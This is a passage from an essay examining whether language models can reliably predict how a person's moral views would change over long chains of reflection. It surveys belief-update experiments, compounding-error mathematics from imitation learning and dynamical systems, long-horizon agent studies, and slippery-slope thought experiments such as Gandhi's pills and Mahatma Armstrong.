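In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the single-step test. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, then rated their view again. Six models predicted each person's second rating from their first rating, personal details and the same comments.

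Five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction. This is encouraging, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini missed the average by only 0.01 points, while its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. Even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 0.64 points on a scale that spans only four points.

The models also got the pattern of change wrong. People usually either kept their view or moved quite far, whereas the models made frequent small adjustments. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were also had almost no relation to the participants' rankings. Misjudging which comments convince people may not matter much for predicting one rating, but it matters for a chain of steps. If Ana changes her mind because of a fact about pigs' intelligence and the model attributes the change to a fact about their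 living conditions, it could predict her present view correctly and then be wrong about which argument will move her next.

Small changes in wording also affected the predictions. For each statement, half of the participants saw a reversed version. People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini 3 Flash predicted a fall of 0.54 points when the statement favored a basic income and 0.05 points when it opposed one.

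The experiment had no control group that answered twice without reading comments, so some of the change the models had to predict may have been random variation in people's answers.

Park and colleagues compared people with control groups in five published experiments, on subjects such as how someone's intentions affect how much others blame them. The simulated effects tended to be larger where the real effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to establish much. Even when given interviews and surveys, the model exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This is partly because researchers calculate effect sizes by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of answers, and simulated people's answers vary too little. But a model that overstates the effect of each piece of reflection would still be a poor choice for simulating a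 chain of them.

Deliberative polls involve much longer reflection than reading a few comments. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes their purpose as finding out what the public "would think" with a better opportunity to consider the issue, which is close to a public version of s₁. But the type of question may matter a great deal. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), these polls can reduce polarization on complex policy matters, as distinct from symbolic issues tied to identity. A model that did well on pension policy might therefore do badly on Ana's views about animals, if eating meat is part of how she sees herself and her family.

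The 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, which Jang and colleagues used, shows how wrong a prediction of deliberation can be. Among the real participants who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the first survey, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session together. The six models' simulated panels started with 29% to 89% in favor. Reading summaries of the arguments moved five of the six in the opposite direction from the real participants, and all six ended with a majority against the reactors. The closest missed the final figure by about 10 points, while a forecast that nobody would change their mind would have missed it by about two.

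The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Jang and colleagues knew only five background facts about each respondent, and the real session included experts, moderators and far more discussion than the simulated one.

Training on real discussions seems to help models simulate how opinions change in a group. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four as they discussed one of 107 topics for about half an hour, and asked for each person's private opinion before and after. Models without this training converged too much. In one comparison, the spread of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.10 points on average for humans and by 0.34 for groups simulated by a small Llama model. After the model was trained on recorded discussions, the spread in its groups shrank by 0.06, which is slightly too little but much closer to the human result.

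One participant distrusted the mainstream news at the start and still did at the end. The untrained model portrayed this person as announcing a change of heart and finishing at the opposite end of the scale, whereas the trained model portrayed them as still distrustful. This is some support for Leike's plan to train models on records of deliberation, at least for deliberation that lasts half an hour.

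### From a real person to a predicted one

Researchers can ask Ana what she thinks at the start of the first step in a chain. The second step starts from ŝ₁, the model's forecast of Ana after the first step, so there is no real person to interview. A single-step test therefore leaves this part of the chain unchecked, however many people take part.

Pohl and colleagues ran a second experiment without giving the models participants' real initial views. The models had to guess each participant's view from personal details and familiarity with the topic, then predict how the comments would change it. All six models failed, including the five that had shown no systematic lean before. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which a simulation that begins with real views moves away from them round by round, until the model is no longer working under the conditions in which it was tested.

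This experiment probably makes the second step look worse than it is, because a guess based on someone's age, job and personality is a much poorer starting point than a forecast based on what they said an hour ago. By step 50, though, the forecast might be little better than such a guess.

Chuang and colleagues tested something closer to a chain of steps, using discussions of only three rounds. In one setting, the model read what the real group had said so far and predicted what a participant would say next. In the other, it continued from remarks it had generated itself. Errors were consistently larger when the model continued from its own remarks. Training reduced the errors but did not remove the gap between the two settings.

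One reason to expect mistakes to persist is that models may treat anything labelled as their own view as settled. Jang and colleagues showed simulated citizens an argument against their current position and varied its stated source. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81 to 93% of the agents switched sides. Agents also changed their minds much less during a discussion if a single line at the beginning restated their position. In a chain, the model reads ŝ₁ as Ana's own view. If ŝ₁ overstates how much she would care about pigs, the model may defend that mistake through the following steps.

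The forecast is also much less detailed than the real person. Park and colleagues' best predictions relied on thousands of words of interview, but any interview with Ana describes her at s₀. After twenty steps, parts of it will be out of date, and the model will have to infer which. It could generate a new interview with the predicted Ana, but this would only sound more detailed and would contain no new information about her.

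Researchers can close some of the gap for the first few steps by having Ana actually take the first step, interviewing her again, and testing the model's prediction of the second step from there. But this test starts from s₁, Ana's real state after the first step, whereas the chain starts its second step from ŝ₁, the model's forecast of that state. A model could therefore pass both single-step tests and still fail when it has to build on its own forecast.

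### What imitation learning says about the gap

Researchers have studied a very similar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, who nearly always stays in the middle of the lane. If the program then makes a small mistake and ends up near the edge of the road, none of its examples show what to do there, so its next decision is likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

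A test on the expert's recordings would not reveal this. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if a learner has a chance ε of making a mistake on each decision in the situations the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over n decisions can be as high as about n²ε.

The square comes from the worst case, in which a single mistake puts the program in unfamiliar territory for good and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake on decision 1 then leads to n mistakes in all, a first mistake on decision 2 leads to n − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular decision is at most ε, so the expected total is at most

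ε × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = εn(n + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 300, this gives about 45 mistakes. If the program stayed as accurate in new situations as it was in the test, we would expect 0.3 mistakes.

The result is a worst-case limit, and real systems often do better. Drivers can steer back to the middle of the road, and people might similarly recover from a mistaken view as they keep reflecting. However, the chain has no equivalent of the car's camera, which shows where the car is even when it nears the edge of the road. The model predicting Ana's 250th step has only its own forecast of her, and if that forecast went wrong at step 40, no later observation will correct it.

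A well-known remedy for the driving problem is DAgger, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The program drives, at first sharing control with the expert, and records the situations it gets into. The expert then says what they would have done in each one, including the bad positions they would never have reached themselves. The program trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones, then drives again and repeats the process. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes each round as training the program to succeed on everything it has seen so far. With enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to n instead of n². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used DAgger to teach programs to steer in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros.

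DAgger works because the expert can judge any situation the program reaches. In a chain of reflection, the only expert on how Ana would respond at s₂₅₀ is the Ana who has reached s₂₅₀, and she doesn't exist. Asking today's Ana to imagine having changed her mind 250 times would mostly show what she imagines, rather than how she would respond at s₂₅₀. Leike's plan avoided this problem only by staying close to the views of living people.

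Researchers could run a limited version of DAgger by taking people through four or five real steps, asking for their views after each one, and training the model on the steps it forecast wrongly. To check somewhat later steps, they could look for people who already resemble the person the model forecasts. If the model predicts that Ana will become a committed defender of farm animals, they could see how people who already are respond to the next argument.

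But these people reached predicted Ana's conclusions by other routes. Someone who has loved animals since childhood may share little else with predicted Ana, and could react quite differently to an argument about special ties. Moral graphs, which join value changes endorsed by different people, also use one person's experience to stand in for another's. If a forecast goes beyond anything people now believe, there is nobody to recruit for the check.

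### Testing several steps together

The ten-step experiment with volunteers described earlier would check the accumulated error directly, because the model uses its own output at each step and nobody corrects it. It would be much better evidence than ten separate single-step tests, since it includes the move from real to predicted starting points.

If the model did well, a supporter of the chain might treat the ten steps as one large validated step and reach depth 300 in only 30 of them. This reduces the number of joins, which helps if the large step is as accurate as a small one. But the second block of ten still begins from a predicted person, so the same problem remains with larger steps.

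Existing data are limited. Chuang and colleagues' discussions lasted half an hour, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong followed people for about two weeks without giving them anything to reflect on. The South Korean poll covers a longer and more serious process, but the organizers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only group totals. Those aren't enough for predicting how one person, such as Ana, would change. The move from 59.3 to 59.2% during the three-day session could mean that almost nobody changed their mind, or that many people did and the changes canceled out.

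Some surveys follow the same people for years and record how their views change. But the participants also get older, have children, change jobs and live through the same news as everyone else, so researchers can't easily tell how much of the change came from reflection, let alone from a specified series of steps. A control group would also be difficult to arrange, because its members would have to avoid thinking about morality for years.

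Long studies also lose participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong began with 461 people and ended with 241, after three short sessions in about two weeks. Of the other 220, 64 didn't complete a later session on time and 156 failed attention checks. The checks are good practice, but they leave a sample of careful people who do what researchers ask. A year of demanding reflection would select much more strongly for patience and an interest in moral argument.

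Dropout distorts the results if the people who leave would have changed differently from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people start a year of reading and discussion about animals that would lead half of them to care more about animals and half to care less. If 80% of the first group finish but only 40% of the second do, the researchers will see 400 people who care more and 200 who care less. Reflection will seem to make two thirds of people care more about animals, when the true share is half. A model trained or tested on these results could score well and still be wrong about Ana, particularly if she is the sort of person who would have quit in March.

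The same problem is worse with people who have already reflected for many years, such as philosophers or monks. They chose that life, often because of values they already had, and few of them wrote down their views in detail beforehand. Researchers could partly correct for selection by recording everyone's views at the start, paying people enough to stay, and tracking down those who leave to ask what they now think.

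Another weakness of old data is that a model's training data may include the outcome. All six of Jang and colleagues' models could correctly give the South Korean panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction. Their simulations were still wrong, and using a fictional plant name made little difference. But if a model correctly predicted the result of a famous past deliberation, researchers would have to work out whether the answer was a forecast or was recalled from training data.

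New studies avoid this, but by the time a five-year test ends, the model that made the forecasts will be out of use. Researchers could start collecting the human answers now and keep them private, then run each new model on the same starting interviews, provided that its training data contained nothing about how the participants had changed.

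## How small errors add up, stay bounded or grow

Suppose researchers have tested one kind of step on thousands of people and found that the model rarely gets it wrong. How much they can infer from this about step 50 depends on how a mistake affects later steps, since it might ruin all of them, fade away or grow.

### When one wrong step ruins the result

In the harshest case, the endpoint is right only if every step is right. Here the per-step error ε is the chance that the model gets a step wrong. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

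With ε = 1%, a chain of 50 steps has about a 61% chance of containing no error (0.99⁵⁰), and a chain of 300 steps has about a 5% chance. With ε = 0.1%, the chances are 95% and 74%.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of success falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. It falls to one half after 69 steps if ε is 1%, and after 693 steps if ε is 0.1%. This is encouraging for long chains, since a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can take about ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls to the same level.

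Errors in Ana's case probably aren't independent, because a model that has misunderstood what she cares about is likely to misjudge several steps for the same reason. But even without independence, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, nε. A chain of fifty steps, each with a 0.1% chance of error, will contain an error at most 5% of the time. If each step has a 1% chance, the limit is 50%, but the true figure could be as low as 1% if all the errors fall in the same few chains. A test that measures only ε can't show where in that range the true figure lies.

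Both formulas need the error rate at the points the chain actually reaches. If the model does worse on a predicted version of Ana than on the people in the test, the total error can grow with the square of n, as in the driving example.

### Errors as distances

Most mistakes about Ana would be matters of degree. The model might predict that she gives pigs slightly more weight than she really would. In this case ε is a distance, the most by which one step's forecast can miss, and e(k) is the gap between the forecast ŝₖ and the true sₖ. The gap after the next step has two sources. The step enlarges or shrinks the old gap by the sensitivity factor L, and the model adds a new error of up to ε:

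e(k + 1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

If the starting description is exactly right, the gap is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) after n. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Sensitivity factor L | Limit after 50 steps | Limit after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1.02 | 0.85 | 190 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 260 billion |

If the unit is the standard deviation of people's answers, no two people's views can be 190 units apart, so the large numbers only mean that the formula no longer guarantees anything. In the 0.9 row, the gap never exceeds 0.10 however long the chain runs, because each step removes a tenth of the old error, which eventually offsets the new error it adds.

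Suppose two versions of Ana are identical except that one cares slightly more about dogs. Learning facts may well bring them closer together, at least in what they believe about pigs, which would make L less than 1. If an argument moves both by the same amount, L is 1. Repairing contradictions could push them apart. The Ana who cares more about dogs might keep that view and raise her concern for pigs, while the other might lower her concern for dogs. L could be very large for people near such a tipping point and close to zero for everyone else.

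The formula uses the worst case, which may be much too pessimistic for a typical chain. Because the factors multiply, typical growth depends on the average of their logarithms. If half the steps double a difference and the other half shrink it to 0.4 of its size, the average factor is 1.2, but one step of each kind together multiplies the difference by 0.8, so it fades. The average logarithm per step, Λ, is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), when Λ is positive, a small difference δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps. With a steady L of 1.1, this takes about 48 steps for a difference of 0.01 and about 72 for a difference of 0.001. An interview with Ana that cut the starting error by a factor of ten would therefore add only 24 steps to the useful length of the chain. Weather forecasts eventually become unreliable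 for the same reason, however good the initial measurements are.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the limit that also covers steps with random outcomes. In its theorem, L is the smaller of the model's sensitivity and that of the process it predicts. To see why the model's sensitivity works, we can compare its next prediction from its forecast of Ana with the one it would make from the real Ana. The two differ by at most L times the old gap, and the one from the real Ana would be off by at most ε. Adding these two amounts gives the formula.

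This helps with testing, because researchers can measure the model's sensitivity without recruiting participants. If that sensitivity is below 1, errors stay bounded however sensitive real people are, provided that the model would still be accurate to within ε if it started from the real Ana at every depth. This condition is premise 2, which nobody can check beyond the first few steps.

Making a model insensitive doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two people's views are one standard deviation apart, and a step of reflection leaves them just as far apart. A model with L = 0.9 will place them at most 0.9 standard deviations apart, so it must be wrong about at least one of them by 0.05 or more, which is five times the ε in the table.

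Engineers who plan with learned models have the same problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as one reason many practical methods predict only a few steps at a time.

### Random errors and a constant bias

Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose L = 1 and the model's errors at each step are independent, as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance after n steps is n × 0.02² and the typical error is 0.02√n. After 50 steps, the typical error is only about 0.14.

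A constant bias adds up instead of canceling out. If the model predicts 0.02 standard deviations too much concern for animals at every step, the error after n steps is 0.02n, which is one standard deviation after 50 steps and six after 300. Several known faults of language models look more like bias than random error. For instance, Park and colleagues' model exaggerated the effects of experiments, and Shao's simulated groups agreed too often.

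A bias of 0.02 is very hard to detect in a single-step test. Bias here is measured in standard deviations of the gap between a person's answer and the model's forecast of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias b at the 5% significance level, researchers need about (1.96 + 0.84)²/b² pairs of forecasts and answers, which is about 19,600 pairs for b = 0.02.

In Pohl and colleagues' test of 391 people, five of six models showed no systematic lean. With one answer from each person, a test of that size can reliably detect only biases of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. A slightly smaller bias could go unnoticed and still add up to a full standard deviation in about seven steps.

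Testing several steps together requires far fewer people than testing one. Over ten steps, a bias of 0.02 per step grows to 0.2. If the gaps between forecasts and answers were no more scattered than after one step, about 200 people would be enough to detect it. If the scatter grew as fast as independent errors can make it grow, researchers would need about 2,000. A single-step test would need 19,600, which is a strong practical reason to run the ten-step experiment with volunteers instead of a larger single-step one. The ten-step experiment would only catch a bias that stays in the same direction, but that kind does the most damage.

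A sensitivity factor below 1 also limits bias. With L = 0.9, the error from a bias of 0.02 per step levels off at 0.2, because each step removes a tenth of the error accumulated so far.

### How many checks are enough

If each step fails at most 0.1% of the time, a 50-step chain fails at most nε = 5% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Showing that a step's failure rate is this low takes many checks, even if every one succeeds.

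If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent checks is (1 − ε)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε, so researchers who see no failures in that many checks can rule out a rate of ε with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ε = 0.1%, it requires 3,000 checks without a failure. Each kind of step needs its own checks, so Ana's four kinds would take 12,000. A single failure among the checks on one kind would raise the number for that kind to about 4,700. A chain of 300 steps would require about 18,000 checks per kind without a failure.

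Recruiting 3,000 people for a short task is possible, but deciding what counts as a failure is harder. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of moral ratings switched between "should" and "should not" within about a week. If answers vary that much, even a perfect forecast of each person's usual answer would be wrong at least 7% of the time, so a run of 3,000 successes would be practically impossible.

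Researchers could ask each question several times, or count only large misses as failures. With the second approach, steps that pass the check may still be slightly wrong. These small misses add up, so the chain has to satisfy both the calculation for failures and the one for accumulated distance.

### Starting the model from two versions of Ana

To estimate the model's sensitivity, researchers can run it twice from almost the same place:

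1. They write two descriptions of Ana that differ in one small respect. In one she would pay 10% more for pork from better farms, and in the other 11%.
2. They take both through the same steps in the same order, and after each step they put the same long list of questions to both predicted Anas.
3. They also run one description several times without any change, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
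4. They repeat this with many pairs and many starting people, and calculate how fast the gap grows. If it grows by 5% per step, L is about 1.05.

The unchanged runs are necessary because noise can look like sensitivity. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) measures growth by starting a second run one millionth away from the first and moving it back to that distance after every step. If both runs contain noise larger than the starting difference, the gap jumps to the size of the noise, which looks like rapid growth. Repeating the measurement with several small starting differences exposes this, because real sensitivity gives the same growth rate for each.

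Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran something close to this test in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. Committees of five model agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. In one version, the researchers removed all randomness, so an exact repeat produced the same discussion. They ran each question in its original wording and in 19 reworded or reformatted forms with the same meaning. The discussions still diverged in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the committee often reached a different decision. When the agents judged independently, their decisions often depended less on the wording.

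Shimao and colleagues also repeated identical discussions on commercial models, set to give the least random answers. On one scenario, the gap between repeats grew by a factor of 1.02 to 1.10 per round, depending on the committee's makeup. Over 50 rounds, steady growth would multiply a difference by about 3 at the lowest rate and by more than 100 at the highest.

However, these figures don't show that L is above 1. Commercial models add fresh noise in every round, and if that noise accumulated at L = 1, the gap would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a constant growth rate to rounds 3 to 20, as Shimao and colleagues did, would then give a factor of about 1.05 per round. The version without randomness is better evidence, because only the small changes of wording could have made those discussions diverge.

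In their experiments, letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, which suggests a remedy. For a chain of reflection this has an obvious drawback, because the arguments Ana has already heard are part of what makes her who she is at that step.

Sensitivity is also very uneven. In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made small changes to a model's internal state at single words. The text changed within the next ten words or word fragments in 11.8% of trials where the model had nearly chosen a different word, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the choice was clear. They followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end, and all 15 still differed in wording, but only three reached a different decision. Most small differences may therefore leave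 the decision unchanged while a few alter it, and an average over a handful of test pairs could easily miss those few.

A short test can also miss errors that grow later. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance to a reasoning model at first left its words unchanged, and the hidden difference between the two runs could shrink. L measured while it was shrinking would have been below 1. Later the two runs produced different words and quickly separated.

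These tests measure the model's sensitivity, which could be quite different from Ana's. Measuring the sensitivity of real reflection would require pairs of people with nearly identical views to go through the same steps, but week-to-week variation in their answers would probably hide the small differences that matter.

### A chain that forgets where it started

A low sensitivity factor keeps errors small, but it also shrinks the differences between people. With L = 0.9, about half of the initial difference between any two people is gone after seven steps, and only about 0.5% remains after 50. Someone who began one standard deviation away from Ana would end up about 0.005 standard deviations from her.

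If thorough reflection brings people together, a forecast of agreement is correct. But a model could also produce agreement by pulling everyone towards its own view. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a mathematical result about chains of learners in which each learns from examples produced by the one before. If the learners update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the chain converges on whatever they were inclined to believe before they saw any examples. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four rounds, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship they started with.

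*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) looked for such a pull in language models. Groups of three agents discussed medical diagnoses for five rounds, and the researchers fitted a rule in which each agent moves partly towards its neighbor's opinion and partly towards a hidden belief of its own. This rule predicted new discussions far better than rules without the hidden belief for Llama-3.1-70B, but the hidden belief helped little or not at all for the other two models.

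A diagnosis has a right answer, and Llama's hidden pull often moved the group closer to it. If a model has a similar pull on farm animals, Ana's forecast could be stable and reproducible yet hardly depend on Ana. The single-step test offers some protection, because researchers can check whether the model brings people who start far apart closer together than the real step does, though the effect may be small over one step.

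### What long tasks show about the formulas

Language models now carry out tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, which gives some idea of how their errors behave in practice. None of the tasks below involves forecasting a person.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that assigned numbers to many common words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of this group had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so ε was not constant.

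To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect with a clean record but still did worse when it contained errors. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn. Newer models have since overtaken it in general ability.

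This is good news for long tasks, but it may not apply to Ana. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may have protected them. A model forecasting Ana's 250th step can't ignore its earlier output, because ŝ₂₄₉ is its only description of who she has become.

More recent studies disagree about whether (1 − ε)ⁿ overestimates or underestimates success on long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake.

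Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*, a test in which agents complete up to 20 linked jobs in a software system. Nineteen models completed 93% of the jobs when doing each one separately. If errors were independent, the models would have completed 41% of the 20-job chains, but they completed 74%, excluding chains that no model ever completed. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier jobs it depended on.

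Error-free chains can also be more common than the formula predicts if errors cluster in some people's chains. Suppose the model has a 0.2% chance of error per step for half of all people and a 5% chance for the other half. The average is 2.6%, so the formula predicts that 0.974⁵⁰, or 27%, of 50-step chains will contain no error. The true figure is 49%, the average of 90% for the first group and 8% for the second. If Ana is in the second group, her chain still has only an 8% chance of being error-free. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real agents, whose runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong.

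The same example shows how a failure rate can seem to improve with depth even though no individual chain becomes more reliable. Of all the chains, 2.6% fail at step 1. Only about 0.6% of the surviving chains fail at step 51, because most of the difficult cases have already failed by then.

Researchers have recently disagreed about whether AI agents' failure rate stays constant during a task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. In February 2026 he withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because new analysis suggested that the rate falls. Zhao (2026) then showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same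 curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five leading models in one dataset, they suggested that either the failure rate rises during a task or tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty.

Anyone who validates a chain on many people should therefore run it several times for each person. Ord also warns about extrapolating to high reliability, because two curves that fit the same data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time. Someone who wants a 95% reliable chain of values could easily make a similar mistake by extrapolating from tests in which half the chains succeed.

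Whether an agent completes a long task may depend less on how rarely it makes errors than on how often it repairs them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes this from a simple model of agents that can go wrong, recover or fail for good. In a version without permanent failure, suppose each step introduces an error with probability q if there isn't one already, and otherwise repairs it with probability r. In the long run, the agent is in error q/(q + r) of the time. With q = 1%, this is about 5% if r is 20%, and 50% if r is only 1%. Repair limits the time spent in error, just as a sensitivity factor below 1 limits how far distances grow.

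### Tasks with a right answer at every step

The best evidence that long chains of steps can stay accurate comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that makes roughly one mistake in a thousand moves, so without correction it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

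The system called the model separately for each move and gave it only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. Several copies of the model voted on each move, and the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted because these were wrong more often. If the copies err independently and a move needs a lead of three votes, an error rate of one in a thousand per vote falls to about one in a billion per move. The full solution then has about a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake.

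A chain of even a million steps is manageable if something corrects errors faster than they accumulate, so the arithmetic of (1 − ε)ⁿ alone doesn't make a chain of 300 steps hopeless. But several features of the puzzle make correction possible, and Ana's reflection may share few of them.

Every move in the puzzle has a known right answer, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a sample of moves from anywhere in it, including near the end. Researchers can sample Ana's early steps but not her 250th. The positions of the 20 disks also describe the state of the puzzle completely, so a model that starts at move 500,000 has all the information it needs. But any description of Ana leaves out most of what might affect her next judgment.

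The copies' mistakes were also mostly unrelated. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But copies that forecast Ana would share whatever the model has misunderstood about people like her, and voting doesn't remove an error that every copy makes. Voting would reduce the random errors, whose total grows only with √n, but leave the bias, whose total grows with n.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a known strategy and coming up with ideas. They expect the second to be harder to break into reliable steps, because it is open-ended and may involve uncertainty that checking can't remove. Deciding what to make of a new argument seems closer to coming up with ideas.

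Some parts of Ana's chain allow correction. If the model predicts that she will come to believe something false about pigs after reading accurate information, a second system can compare that belief with the evidence. It can also check whether the views the model predicts for her after step D still contradict each other. These checks could keep L below 1 for her factual beliefs, and errors in them might stay small over a very long chain. The checks can't determine whether she would resolve the contradiction by caring more about pigs or less about dogs. There may be a fact about which she would choose, but the only way to find out is to take the real Ana that far along the chain and ask her.

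## When every step is endorsed but the total change is not

Suppose the model correctly predicts what Ana would become at every step, and she agrees to each change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. That settles predictive trust, but an AI that acted on s₃₀₀ might still be acting against Ana, because the Ana alive today has approved only the first step. Step 300 is approved by a version of her that the previous 299 steps produced.

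### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Alexander then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

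The original Gandhi might decide, on reflection, that five pills are safe and a sixth is not. But the choice about the sixth belongs to 95%-Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. If each successive Gandhi accepts becoming up to 5% more murderous, he ends up killing everyone in sight.

If each pill removes one percentage point, his reluctance is gone after 100 pills. If each removes 1% of what is left, his reluctance falls more slowly but keeps falling, with half of it gone after 69 pills and about 5% remaining after 300.

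Each Gandhi knows what the next pill does and chooses correctly by his own standards, but each pill also weakens the attitude he will use to judge the next one. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes are like this when changing a rule also changes people's opinion about how the rules should change. On this account, some of Ana's steps are riskier than others. Learning how farms keep pigs mostly tells her more about things she already cares about, but accepting that equal suffering counts equally gives her a new standard that she will use to judge every later argument about animals.

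The Gandhi example doesn't quite fit the chain. Endorsing a change in values means judging it an improvement, but each version of Gandhi takes the pill because he thinks a million dollars is worth a small loss. Someone could reply that a chain made only of real improvements, with no bribes, would be safe.

### Seven improvements

*Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a path that his own extrapolated volition might take with no one paying him to change. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. The second becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts caring more about animals. The third can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. The fourth worries that nobody can define sentience clearly, so he extends it to all living things. The fifth finds the boundary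 of life unclear too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth finds beauty in everything and therefore values everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He doesn't count it in the seventh version's favor that it developed from him, since torture could probably make him accept any values. In a large conflict, he would want his initial values to win. Knowing where the path led, he would also want to change it, even though wanting to be more altruistic and to learn more had both sounded good.

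Several commenters replied that the reasoning in the steps is bad. The lack of a sharp line between sentient and non-sentient things doesn't make all living things equally sentient, and valuing "all worthwhile things" is circular. A wiser Armstrong should be better at noticing such mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the example, and it gives some hope for chains in which each step really does improve the person's thinking. But the process would then depend on the quality of the arguments rather than on the person's endorsement, and somebody else would have to judge that quality.

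Another commenter imagined showing Armstrong's path to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden step and what general rule forbids it. The human isn't smart enough to answer, so they ask for a little more intelligence. The AI then wants a rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

### Heaps and spectrums

The sorites paradox raises a similar difficulty. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and it seems that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Applied 9,999 times, that rule implies that a single grain is a heap. Most philosophers reject the rule, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which the heap ends, although nobody can know it. Others think each removal makes "this is a heap" slightly less true, and these small losses add up.

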